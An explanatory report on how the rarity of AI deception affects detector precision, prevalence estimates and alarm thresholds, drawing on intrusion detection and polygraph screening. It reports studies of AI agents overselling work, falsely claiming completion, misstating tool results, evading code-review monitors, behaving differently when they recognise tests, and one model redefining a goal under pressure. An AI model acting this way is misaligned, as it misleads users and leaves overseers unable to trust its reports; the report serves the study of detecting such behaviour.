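# How the rarity of deception shapes AI detectors, audits and the incentive to deceive

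## What a base rate does to an alarm

An AI system deceives when it causes or sustains a false belief in someone despite having the information to avoid doing so. For example, a coding assistant deceives if it reports that the tests passed when the output it received shows that they failed. Developers and outside evaluators look for deception by reading transcripts, setting up trial tasks and, increasingly, running detectors. A detector is any automatic procedure that gives a case a score for deception. Some detectors are language models that read a transcript and judge it. Others are probes, which are small classifiers that work on the numbers inside a model while it produces its answer.

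Nearly all the cases a detector scores are honest, because models rarely deceive spontaneously. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites this rarity in explaining why it used deception games, instructions to lie and disreputable personas to collect fresh examples for its probes. The base rate, written *p* here, is the share of all cases that are deceptive. When *p* is small, most alarms are false, even from a detector with excellent test results.

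The same traffic can have different base rates *p*, because researchers define deception differently. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by looking for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and so leave out statements that are true but misleading. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying in nearly the same way. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) counts a response as deceptive only if something earlier in the conversation directly contradicts it. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which covers any report that materially misleads the user, given the record of what the agent had observed and done. If an agent finishes half a job and mentions only that half, its report would count as deceptive under this definition, even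 though the report may contain no falsehood.

### From base rate to precision

A detector gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a chosen threshold. At a given threshold, the true-positive rate, *t*, is the share of deceptive cases that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of honest cases that do. The person who receives an alarm wants to know how likely that case is to be deceptive. This is the precision, the share of alarms that come from deceptive cases, and *t* and *f* alone don't determine it.

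Take N cases. Of these, *p*N are deceptive, and they raise *pt*N alarms. The other (1 − *p*)N are honest and raise (1 − *p*)*f*N false alarms. Divide the real alarms by all the alarms, and N cancels:

precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of evidence given its cause into the probability of the cause given the evidence.

Suppose a company runs a million interactions through a detector with *t* = 95% and *f* = 1%, and 1 in 10,000 is deceptive. The 100 deceptive interactions raise 95 alarms. The 999,900 honest ones raise 9,999. Precision is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%.

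Those detector figures may be optimistic. Cooney and colleagues re-examined a 2025 probe whose developers had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after correction the probe caught 73.2%. That is a serious loss for anyone trying to find deceptive cases, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 it lowers precision only from about 0.95% to 0.73%. Raising *t* from 95% to 100% would increase precision only to about 1%, while keeping *t* at 95% and cutting *f* tenfold would increase it to 8.7%. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, *pt* must equal (1 − *p*)*f*, which here puts *f* at 0.0095%, or one false alarm in roughly 10,500 honest cases. As a rule of thumb, even odds require a false-positive rate about as low as the base rate.

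The table keeps the detector fixed and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Real alarms per million cases | False alarms per million cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Research datasets tend to sit near the top of this table. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, split theirs evenly between falsehoods and honest statements, which is sensible for training a probe but a poor guide to how often its alarms will be correct in use. The usual summary statistic, AUROC, doesn't reflect the base rate. It is the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one, and it is the same in every row. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses AUROC as its main measure and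 leaves performance under strict false-positive limits to future work, though it acknowledges that real deployments need such limits. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026), which covers impersonation in voice and video calls, proposes that evaluators report precision together with the base rate they assume.

The alarm is still useful. It multiplies the odds of deception by *t*/*f*, which is 95 in the example, raising the chance of deception from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. Someone who checked all 10,094 alarms would find 95 of the 100 deceptive cases after looking at about 1% of the traffic. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of reading the detector's 95% or 99% as the chance that an alarm is right.

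### Axelsson's argument about computer intrusion

Computer security researchers faced this problem a generation earlier. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) begins with a medical example in which a test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that Axelsson admitted had surprised him too.

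He then imagined a small computer installation with a few dozen users, a few tens of workstations and one security officer who has other duties. It generates a million audit records a day. Intruders make two attempts a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. With a more believable true-positive rate of 70%, the figure is 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, even a detector that catches every intrusion has a precision of about 2%. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, so at that higher rate the officer would face about 100 false alarms and two real ones daily. Axelsson expected that the officer would soon ignore all the alarms.

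Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector more than the ability to recognise intrusions does. In published tests, several systems had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario allowed, though a few came close to what it required, including the best performer in a large evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA. His arithmetic is correct, but his inputs are less certain. He called his probabilities subjective, and he had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, only studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships.

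Some twenty years later, Erbacher (2022) reviewed what had changed in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*. False-positive rates had improved at best tenfold, while the volume of data had grown by much more. Erbacher took one campus network's inbound traffic in 2011, about 120 million packets an hour, and applied a false-positive percentage of 0.37%, which was good for the field. That would produce some 440,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. This is close to a worst case because it judges every packet separately, and Erbacher concedes that analysing whole sessions is less problematic. Still, merging alerts would have to reduce their number by several orders of magnitude before a normal security team could cope.

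Erbacher also found that researchers no longer agreed on what "false alarm rate" meant. Some divide false alarms by honest cases, some divide them by all alarms, and some use the term for the share of attacks missed. For the detector in the worked example, these definitions give 1%, 99% and 5%, respectively. One survey had compared such figures as though they measured the same thing.

His verdict that the field had forgotten Axelsson's paper is probably too strong, since many of his examples came from the first pages of a Google Scholar search. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the base-rate fallacy fully present in 10% of them. Each of the ten pitfalls it checked for, including this one, affected at least 17% of the papers when partial cases are counted, and more than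 half the papers used performance measures that were at least partly unsuitable. Of the 49 researchers who answered its survey, 77% thought the fallacy was frequent in security papers. Knowing about the fallacy in general does not seem to prevent people from committing it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a team that built a detector for malicious commands, got far more false positives than it expected, and only afterwards traced the excess to the base rate. The team explained the error with Axelsson's disease example.

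### The base rate as cause and as effect

So far *p* has been a given, like the incidence of a disease. Detector designers need to treat it that way, because they use an estimate of *p* to calculate the false-positive rate they can tolerate and the number of alarms somebody will have to check. But unlike the incidence of most diseases, the incidence of deception may depend on how good the test is, because people who expect to be caught have a reason to stay honest.

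For AI systems, the effect can also run through training, in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others, sometimes with a detector's help. Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector can induce honesty or evasion. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) measures the share of responses that are both deceptive and undetected. Without a detector, training on the judgments of a cheap reviewer who usually prefers the deceptive answer can raise that share, because the model learns to exploit the reviewer's weaknesses. The base rate of deception therefore depends partly on oversight.

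The two roles of *p* interfere with each other. If oversight works and deception falls from 1 case in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the same detector's precision drops from 8.7% to 0.9%, and a manager who watches only precision will conclude that it has stopped working. Now suppose deception stays at 1 in 1,000 but the detector's true-positive rate falls from 95% to 9.5%, because most of the deception is now of a kind it misses. Both scenarios produce 95 real alarms and just under 10,000 false ones per million cases. To tell success from failure, somebody has to examine cases that raised no alarm.

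### Rare interactions, rare models, rare developers

"Deception is rare" can mean that few interactions are deceptive, that few models deceive, or that few developers deceive. People easily confuse these claims, but evidence for one may not support another.

To show that deceptive interactions are rare, a researcher needs a random sample of ordinary use and a reliable way to tell whether each interaction was deceptive. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the sample needs about 30,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of including at least one deceptive case. The researcher must also define what counts as one interaction. Axelsson had to decide how many audit records made up an event, and the same problem arises with agents that work through many steps. Zhang and colleagues set one probe's threshold to flag 1% of neutral turns, but they counted its successes per complete run. Runs in their benchmark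 averaged 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, an honest run of that length would have about a 15% chance of triggering at least one false alarm.

Finding out whether deceptive models are rare requires giving many models the same tasks. In the *AgentDecept* tasks, which put agents under pressure, an AI judge found deception in none of 472 runs of Claude Opus 5 and in 114 of 459 runs (24.8%) of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The pooled rate for all nine models is about 10%, which would badly mislead anyone setting up a detector for either of those two. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a set of software-engineering tasks, drew deceptive responses from all seven models tested, and GPT-5.5's rate was 2.5% on one type of task and 44% on another. Both benchmarks were designed to provoke deception, so their results are better evidence of differences between models than of the base rate in ordinary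 use.

When a few actors deceive and most are honest, repeated alarms can add up as evidence against a particular actor. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats computer intrusion this way, with *p* as the proportion of hackers among users. If a model deceives in a quarter of its runs, the detector from the worked example will raise an alarm in about 24 runs in 100, compared with 1 false positive in 100 for an honest model. A hundred runs are enough to tell the two apart. If a model deceives only once in 10,000 runs, its alarm rate is 1.009% instead of 1%. Even an auditor who knew the false-positive rate exactly would need around 4.5 million runs before the excess reached twice its standard error.

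Developers deceive when they give customers, auditors or a government a false picture of their models. Too few companies build the most capable systems to estimate how often this happens, so a figure such as "one developer in twenty" would mostly be somebody's prior opinion. Transcripts help little, because an honest model can belong to a company that conceals its test results. The useful evidence comes from internal records, staff testimony, and comparing what a company published with what it knew at the time.

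## Measuring how often AI systems deceive

To estimate a base rate, researchers label a random sample of transcripts from real use and calculate what share are deceptive. The sample may be too small to contain rare cases, or it may leave out the users and tasks that produce most of them. Large samples contain too many transcripts for people to read, so a detector usually labels them, and its errors carry over into the estimate.

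### When the sample contains no deception

Suppose reviewers check *n* randomly chosen cases and find no deception. If the base rate of deception is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate, and call this the rule of three. With 100,000 clean cases, reviewers can rule out only rates above about 0.003%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handled a billion messages a day would still produce about 30,000 deceptive ones daily.

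The rule of three assumes that the checker recognises every deceptive case. If a detector does the checking and catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and if it catches none, a clean sample sets no bound at all. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a case close to that extreme. They studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, and its automated quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations. The rule would put the failure rate below 3%, yet people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. These were ordinary faults, such as mishandled order confirmations, and a language model acting as judge often detected them, recording a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But the gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and its developers had never connected it to the judge's scores.

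Larger samples give better estimates, but labelling them costs money. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest gets more from its labelling budget when it measures how often users see forbidden content. The company oversamples items that a risk model scores as suspicious, then gives them less weight, so that an item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. The sample then contains more violations, and the estimate stays unbiased. The same method could work for deception if the risk score is at least somewhat related to it. Deceptive cases that look harmless would still be hard to find, and the few that entered the sample would each count heavily in the estimate.

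### Correcting for the detector's errors

When a detector supplies the labels, the observed rate is the share of cases that raise an alarm. Deceptive cases contribute *pt* to it and honest ones (1 − *p*)*f*. Setting the sum equal to the observed rate and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

The Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978, estimates how common deception is from the share of sessions a judge flags and the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as judges. Suppose a judge flags 1.9% of all sessions, including 1% of the honest ones and 80% of the deceptive ones. The estimated rate of deception is (1.9 − 1)/(80 − 1), or about 1.1%. About 10 of every 19 flags would be false alarms.

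The corrected rate depends heavily on the false-positive rate, *f*. An observed rate of 1.9% would be corrected to about 2.3% if *f* were 0.1%, and to zero if *f* were 1.9%. When violations are rare, missed cases distort the estimate much less than false positives do, as Dobi and colleagues show. If the true rate and *f* are both 0.1%, the observed rate is nearly double the true rate, whereas missing a tenth of the violations lowers the estimate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to reduce false positives, and applies the correction once *f* exceeds about a tenth of the observed rate.

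If *f* is higher than the observed rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews written by scientists and by AI, sets the estimate to zero when this happens. Its classifier had an *f* of about 3.2%, so any observed rate below that gave an estimate of zero. The 3.2% came from 3 errors in 94 cases, which is compatible with a true *f* from about 0.7% to 9%. That range is far too wide for measuring a behaviour that occurs in 1% of cases. By the rule of three, showing that *f* is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 carefully labelled honest cases with no false alarms.

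Estimating *t* is harder still, because it requires known deceptive cases. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) released 10,919 labelled transcripts of AI agents partly because researchers had no public collection of real incidents for testing their monitors. Examples that people produce on request may be easier to catch than spontaneous ones. If *t* is not much higher than *f*, the denominator of the correction is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate then becomes unstable.

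### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A company with millions of users can sample real conversations, but only with models it has already released. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast a new OpenAI model's rate of misbehavior before anyone outside the company used it.

To forecast how often an unreleased model would misbehave, researchers drew random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They deleted everything after each message and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit then searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed yet. For each known kind, a grader (GPT-5 Thinking with a fixed prompt) labelled the replies, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After the release, the same graders labelled real conversations with the new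 model to check the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories of behaviour. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The sample excluded business accounts, the coding product Codex and anything with a file attached, so the results provide little evidence about the long agentic tasks in which false reports of success can do the most damage. The team registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance, then revised them after the release but before anyone had looked at the outcomes.

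OpenAI's usual test consists of difficult prompts that caused misbehaviour in the past. Among categories whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). All 13 cases concern forbidden content such as hate or extremism, because the usual test doesn't cover deception. Across all the tracked categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

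A much simpler forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Many rates had barely changed, which favours a forecast of no change. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation was closer in 8. Developers most need to know about these categories, but nobody can tell in advance which they will be.

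Seven of the categories involve false or misleading statements. The table gives their rates per 100,000 replies.

| What the grader looked for | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as true what the model's own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
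| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

The method did best here on tool results, where it predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the live product. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a problem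 they say they have since fixed. They calculate that with a perfect replica the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as 1.5-fold.

A reply can fall into several categories, so adding up the last column would count some replies twice. The share of replies in at least one category is between the largest single rate, 0.32%, and the column's total, 1.1%. That is about 1 in 300 to 1 in 90, far more than the 1 in 10,000 in the earlier worked example, although some of these replies may be careless rather than deceptive.

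These are also rates of alarms, without a Rogan-Gladen correction for the grader's errors. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.2% of honest replies could produce nearly all of GPT-5.4's 206.8 flags per 100,000 replies for tool results. That is unlikely, because the grader raised only 65 flags per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2, so its false-positive rate there was at most about 0.065%. If the rate was no higher for GPT-5.4, at least 140 of the 207 flags were correct.

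Finding an unknown kind of deception takes a larger sample than counting a known one. The GPT-5.4 sample held about 700,000 conversations, so by the rule of three, a behaviour that never appeared in it would have a rate below about 0.0004%. But Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new behaviours. These assumptions raised the smallest rate they could rule out to about 0.003%. They found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real conversations, but this method would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

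### Coding agents in real use

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organisation Transluce, covers the agentic work that OpenAI's main analysis left out. It examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. The sessions came from Transluce's staff and from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions collected from open-source developers' repositories.

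Transluce measured two behaviours, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or better tested than the evidence in the session supports, even though the agent had access to that evidence. This is close to this report's definition of deception. Monitor evasion means weakening a review or monitoring process without the user's permission. An agent can do this without making a false statement, so the rate of monitor evasion is not strictly a rate of deception.

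A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session against a detailed written rubric. When it marked a case as severe, meaning that the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued as strongly as it could that the behaviour was absent and then decided whether to overturn the verdict. This check lowers *f*, but it can't recover cases that the judge missed, and it may throw out some real ones. The severe rates are therefore more likely than the rates for all cases to be too low.

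| Behaviour and source | Sessions | All cases | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling, SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Overselling, Transluce staff | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, SWE-chat | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Monitor evasion, Transluce staff | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The headline figures of 1.8% and 1.9% come from SWE-chat alone. Pooling both sources lowers each to about 1.1%. Which figure is closer to the rate for coding agents in general depends on which source's sessions are more typical, and neither source covers a random sample of programmers.

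One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases, almost half. Without them, the rate would be roughly 1.1% instead of 1.9%. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions may have contained unusually explicit rules about code review, which gave the agents more rules to break. Many other sessions had no review process, so evasion could not occur in them. The rate per session therefore depends both on how often sessions have oversight, which will vary between companies, and on how often agents evade it.

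Clustering also makes the estimate less certain than the sample size suggests. If half the cases come from one person, we would learn little about everyone else from another thousand of that person's sessions. Transluce warns against comparing models on these data, because people used different models for different work. The overselling rates ran from 17.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but each is based on fewer than 50 sessions.

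### Why provoked deception gives no base rate

Deception rates are much higher on benchmarks built to provoke it. *SWE-DeceptionBench* starts from 60 ordinary software tasks. One version of each task adds demands that no one could meet, such as proof that a program has no defects after three days of testing. A response counts as deceptive if the model recognises the problem in its reasoning and still presents the goal as achievable. In another version, the user openly asks for help misleading someone else. Each version also includes either pressure, such as a threat of consequences for failure, or a promised reward.

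On the impossible tasks, GPT-5.5 deceived in 2.5% of cases under neutral conditions, 5.8% with a reward and 55% under pressure, while Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 3.3% to 1.7%. In one case under pressure, GPT-5.5 redefined a "zero-defect launch" as a launch with no open blocking defects in the tests so far, and reported that the software qualified.

The same model can also score very differently on different benchmarks. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, gave three models three sets of tasks under neutral instructions. Their monitor flagged 0% of responses from the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on one set, 27% on another and 47% on the third. Under instructions to give a false answer, Qwen3-32B's rate rose as high as 98%, and another of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, reached 100% on one set. Each figure is a rate for a particular kind of situation.

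The base rate of deception is an average over all the situations in which people use a model, weighted by how common they are. A benchmark measures how often the model deceives in one situation, but not how common that situation is. Suppose that 1 in 100 coding requests contains an impossible demand and that a tenth of those also put the model under pressure. If GPT-5.5 behaved as it did in the benchmark and never deceived otherwise, its base rate would be 0.9% × 2.5% plus 0.1% × 55%, or about 0.08%. Pressured requests would make up only a thousandth of the traffic but account for about 70% of the deception. Someone who set up a detector using the 55% figure would overestimate the base rate by a factor of about 700. The benchmark is still useful for finding where deception is likely, and a developer could combine its results with a survey of real requests to estimate the base rate.

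### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. If it becomes more honest, the measured rate of deception will be too low. The rate could also be too high, for example if the model treats an artificial scenario as a game in which bluffing is allowed. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't fix either problem, because the behaviour in the sample differs from the behaviour in real use even if the detector labels every response correctly.

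To measure how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it whether each came from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

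A model may recognise a test when asked without having thought about it during the task, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model explicitly reasoned that someone was evaluating it in 27% of tests for scheming and 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about the oversight process more generally in 62% of the scheming tests and 0.12% of real conversations. These figures don't show how much this reasoning changed its behaviour, but they are a reason to trust replayed conversations over invented scenarios when estimating a rate.

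Replay is harder in agentic work, where a reply may depend on hundreds of tool calls. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to forecast, so the team had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code and other records, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

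### Disputed labels

People can disagree about whether a transcript is deceptive. Two researchers who labelled 100 responses from *SWE-DeceptionBench* agreed on 92% of responses to impossible tasks and 90% of responses to requests for help with deception. The benchmark's automatic judge matched the final human labels 94% of the time. That accuracy would be too low for measuring a behaviour with a base rate of 1%. If the judge misclassified 6% of honest responses and 6% of deceptive ones, it would flag 6.9% of all responses, nearly seven times the true rate.

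Many of the disputes are about intent. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that models often misrepresent their work without any sign in their reasoning that they planned to. Typically, the reasoning only mentions that the model will now summarise what it has done. The post leaves open whether this reflects an intention to deceive or a habit that happens to mislead. A researcher who requires evidence of a plan will count few such cases, while Transluce's rubric counts them if accurate information was available to the agent. OpenAI's category for fabricated facts includes a claim only if the model's reasoning shows that it knows the claim is untrue. If later models reason less openly, this rate will fall even if they are no more honest, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

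Deception by omission is easy to undercount. Transluce found it harder to detect than false claims, because the judge has to check a whole session to establish that the agent's report left something out. Better statistics won't settle these questions, since *t* and *f* are measured against somebody's labels. A published rate is easier to interpret if it comes with the rubric and the share of close calls, so that readers can see how much a stricter or looser reading would change it.

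### What outsiders can estimate

Independent researchers don't have access to ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with the rates in real use.

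The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. They are accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand replies from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand, but they are a poor basis for judging whether a new model is better than the last. Williams and colleagues ran a version of this test using WildChat and identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

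The public data work worst for deception. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as closely tied to agentic use, and these include fabricated facts, misreported tool results, false claims of completed work and concealed uncertainty. Errors in the six were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. The post also gives an average error of 3.6-fold across all the misalignment categories, so the larger figure probably reflects a different way of averaging or a few extreme errors. Short chats from 2023 contain few of the situations in which a current agent might misreport its work.

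Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error for misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

The threefold figure depends on OpenAI's cooperation, because only the company could compare the public estimates with its private logs. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may predict other developers' models less well. An outsider who replays it with a competitor's model can estimate a rate, but won't know how far off the estimate is until that competitor compares it with its own logs.

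## Setting the alarm threshold when deception is rare

Once a developer has estimated the base rate, someone has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more deception but also sends more honest cases to review. The best threshold depends on the base rate, and if deception is rare enough, that threshold lets most of it through.

### The threshold that minimises cost

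Suppose a review costs *c* and catching a deceptive case is worth *B*. If a case has probability *q* of being deceptive, the expected benefit of reviewing it is *qB*, which exceeds the cost when *q* > *c*/*B*. In odds, the condition is *q*/(1 − *q*) > *c*/(*B* − *c*).

Before anyone looks at the score, the odds of deception are *p*/(1 − *p*). The score multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is among deceptive cases than among honest ones. The detector should therefore raise an alarm when

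likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*c*/(*B* − *c*))

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives a more general version with a separate payoff for each of the four possible outcomes. When deception is rare and *B* is much larger than *c*, the required likelihood ratio is close to *c*/(*pB*). If the base rate falls tenfold, this ratio rises tenfold, unless catching a case also becomes ten times as valuable.

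Suppose the scores of honest cases are normally distributed with a mean of 0, and those of deceptive cases with a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of *x* then has a likelihood ratio of e^(3*x* − 4.5), and the best threshold is 1.5 plus a third of the natural logarithm of the required likelihood ratio. Let *c* be 1 and *B* be 101, so that a case is worth reviewing if it has at least a 1 in 101 chance of being deceptive.

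| Base rate | Required likelihood ratio | Best threshold | Deceptive cases caught (*t*) | False-positive rate (*f*) | Alarms per million cases | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 17.2% | 212,000 | 23% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.50 | 93.4% | 6.7% | 76,000 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2.27 | 76.8% | 1.2% | 12,400 | 6.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3.04 | 48.6% | 0.12% | 1,250 | 3.9% |
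| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 3.80 | 21.1% | 0.007% | 74 | 2.9% |

The detector is equally good in every row, and very good by current standards. Yet in the last row, where ten cases in each million are deceptive, the best policy misses about eight of them. Catching more would lead to wasted reviews that outweigh the benefit of the extra catches. With these costs, a policy has a net benefit even when only one in 35 of its alarms is correct, so low precision isn't a sign of a bad threshold here either.

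Keeping an old threshold after deception becomes rarer can waste many reviews. If a company sets its threshold for a base rate of 5% and deception then falls to 0.1%, it will review about 173,000 cases per million to make catches worth 99,000. With the right threshold, it would review 12,400 and make catches worth about 78,000. People who set thresholds by judgment tend to make this mistake. Meyer and Kuchar cite a long series of experiments in which people adjusted their thresholds too little for the base rate and the payoffs, which psychologists call "sluggish beta".

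The value of a catch matters as much as the base rate. If a deception that occurs once in 100,000 cases were a hundred times as harmful (*B* of about 10,000), the best threshold would be that in the 0.1% row, and the detector would catch 77% of the deceptions. A developer may therefore want a low threshold for false reports about safety tests and a high one for exaggerated claims about code cleanup. The rule treats *p* as fixed, so it leaves out any deception that a higher catch rate would deter.

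### Polygraph tests for spies

The US government faced this trade-off when it used polygraphs, which record heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, to look for spies among its employees. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrated the problem with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies. In this example, the polygraph had an accuracy index, or AUROC, of 0.90.

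With a sensitive threshold, 8 of the 10 spies would fail the test, along with 1,598 loyal employees. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of loyal employees who fail to 39, but 8 of the spies would then pass. These figures assume a more accurate polygraph than the evidence suggests. The median accuracy index in the laboratory data that the National Research Council collected was 0.86, and the council expected real screening to be less accurate than laboratory tests about a specific mock crime.

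Moving from the strict threshold to the sensitive one catches 6 more spies and adds 1,565 investigations, or about 261 for each extra spy. Under the cost rule, the sensitive threshold is better if catching a spy is worth more than 261 investigations, which may well be true when the spy could pass on nuclear secrets.

The council nevertheless found both options unacceptable for the Department of Energy's laboratories, because the sensitive test would cast suspicion on too many loyal people and the strict one would miss too many threats. One of its reasons undermines the cost rule's assumption that a review settles the case. Doctors can follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, but the council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. An investigation might leave a loyal employee under suspicion for years, so *c* would have to include damaged careers and the loss of skilled staff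 as well as investigators' time. The council thought screening might still deter some spies, since deterrence depends on what people believe about the test, but warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other security measures.

The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* describes how the department later cut testing from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, limiting it to the most sensitive positions. Narrowing the group in this way can improve precision without a better test. If all 10 spies in the council's example were among 2,500 people tested, the base rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the sensitive threshold would produce about 400 false alarms instead of 1,598. Ho and colleagues suggest the same approach for impersonation on calls, checking only at high-value moments such as a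 large transfer.

### Correcting scores for a new base rate

Many detectors produce a probability instead of a raw score. That probability reflects the base rate in the training data, which is often 50%. To correct it, convert it to odds and multiply by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

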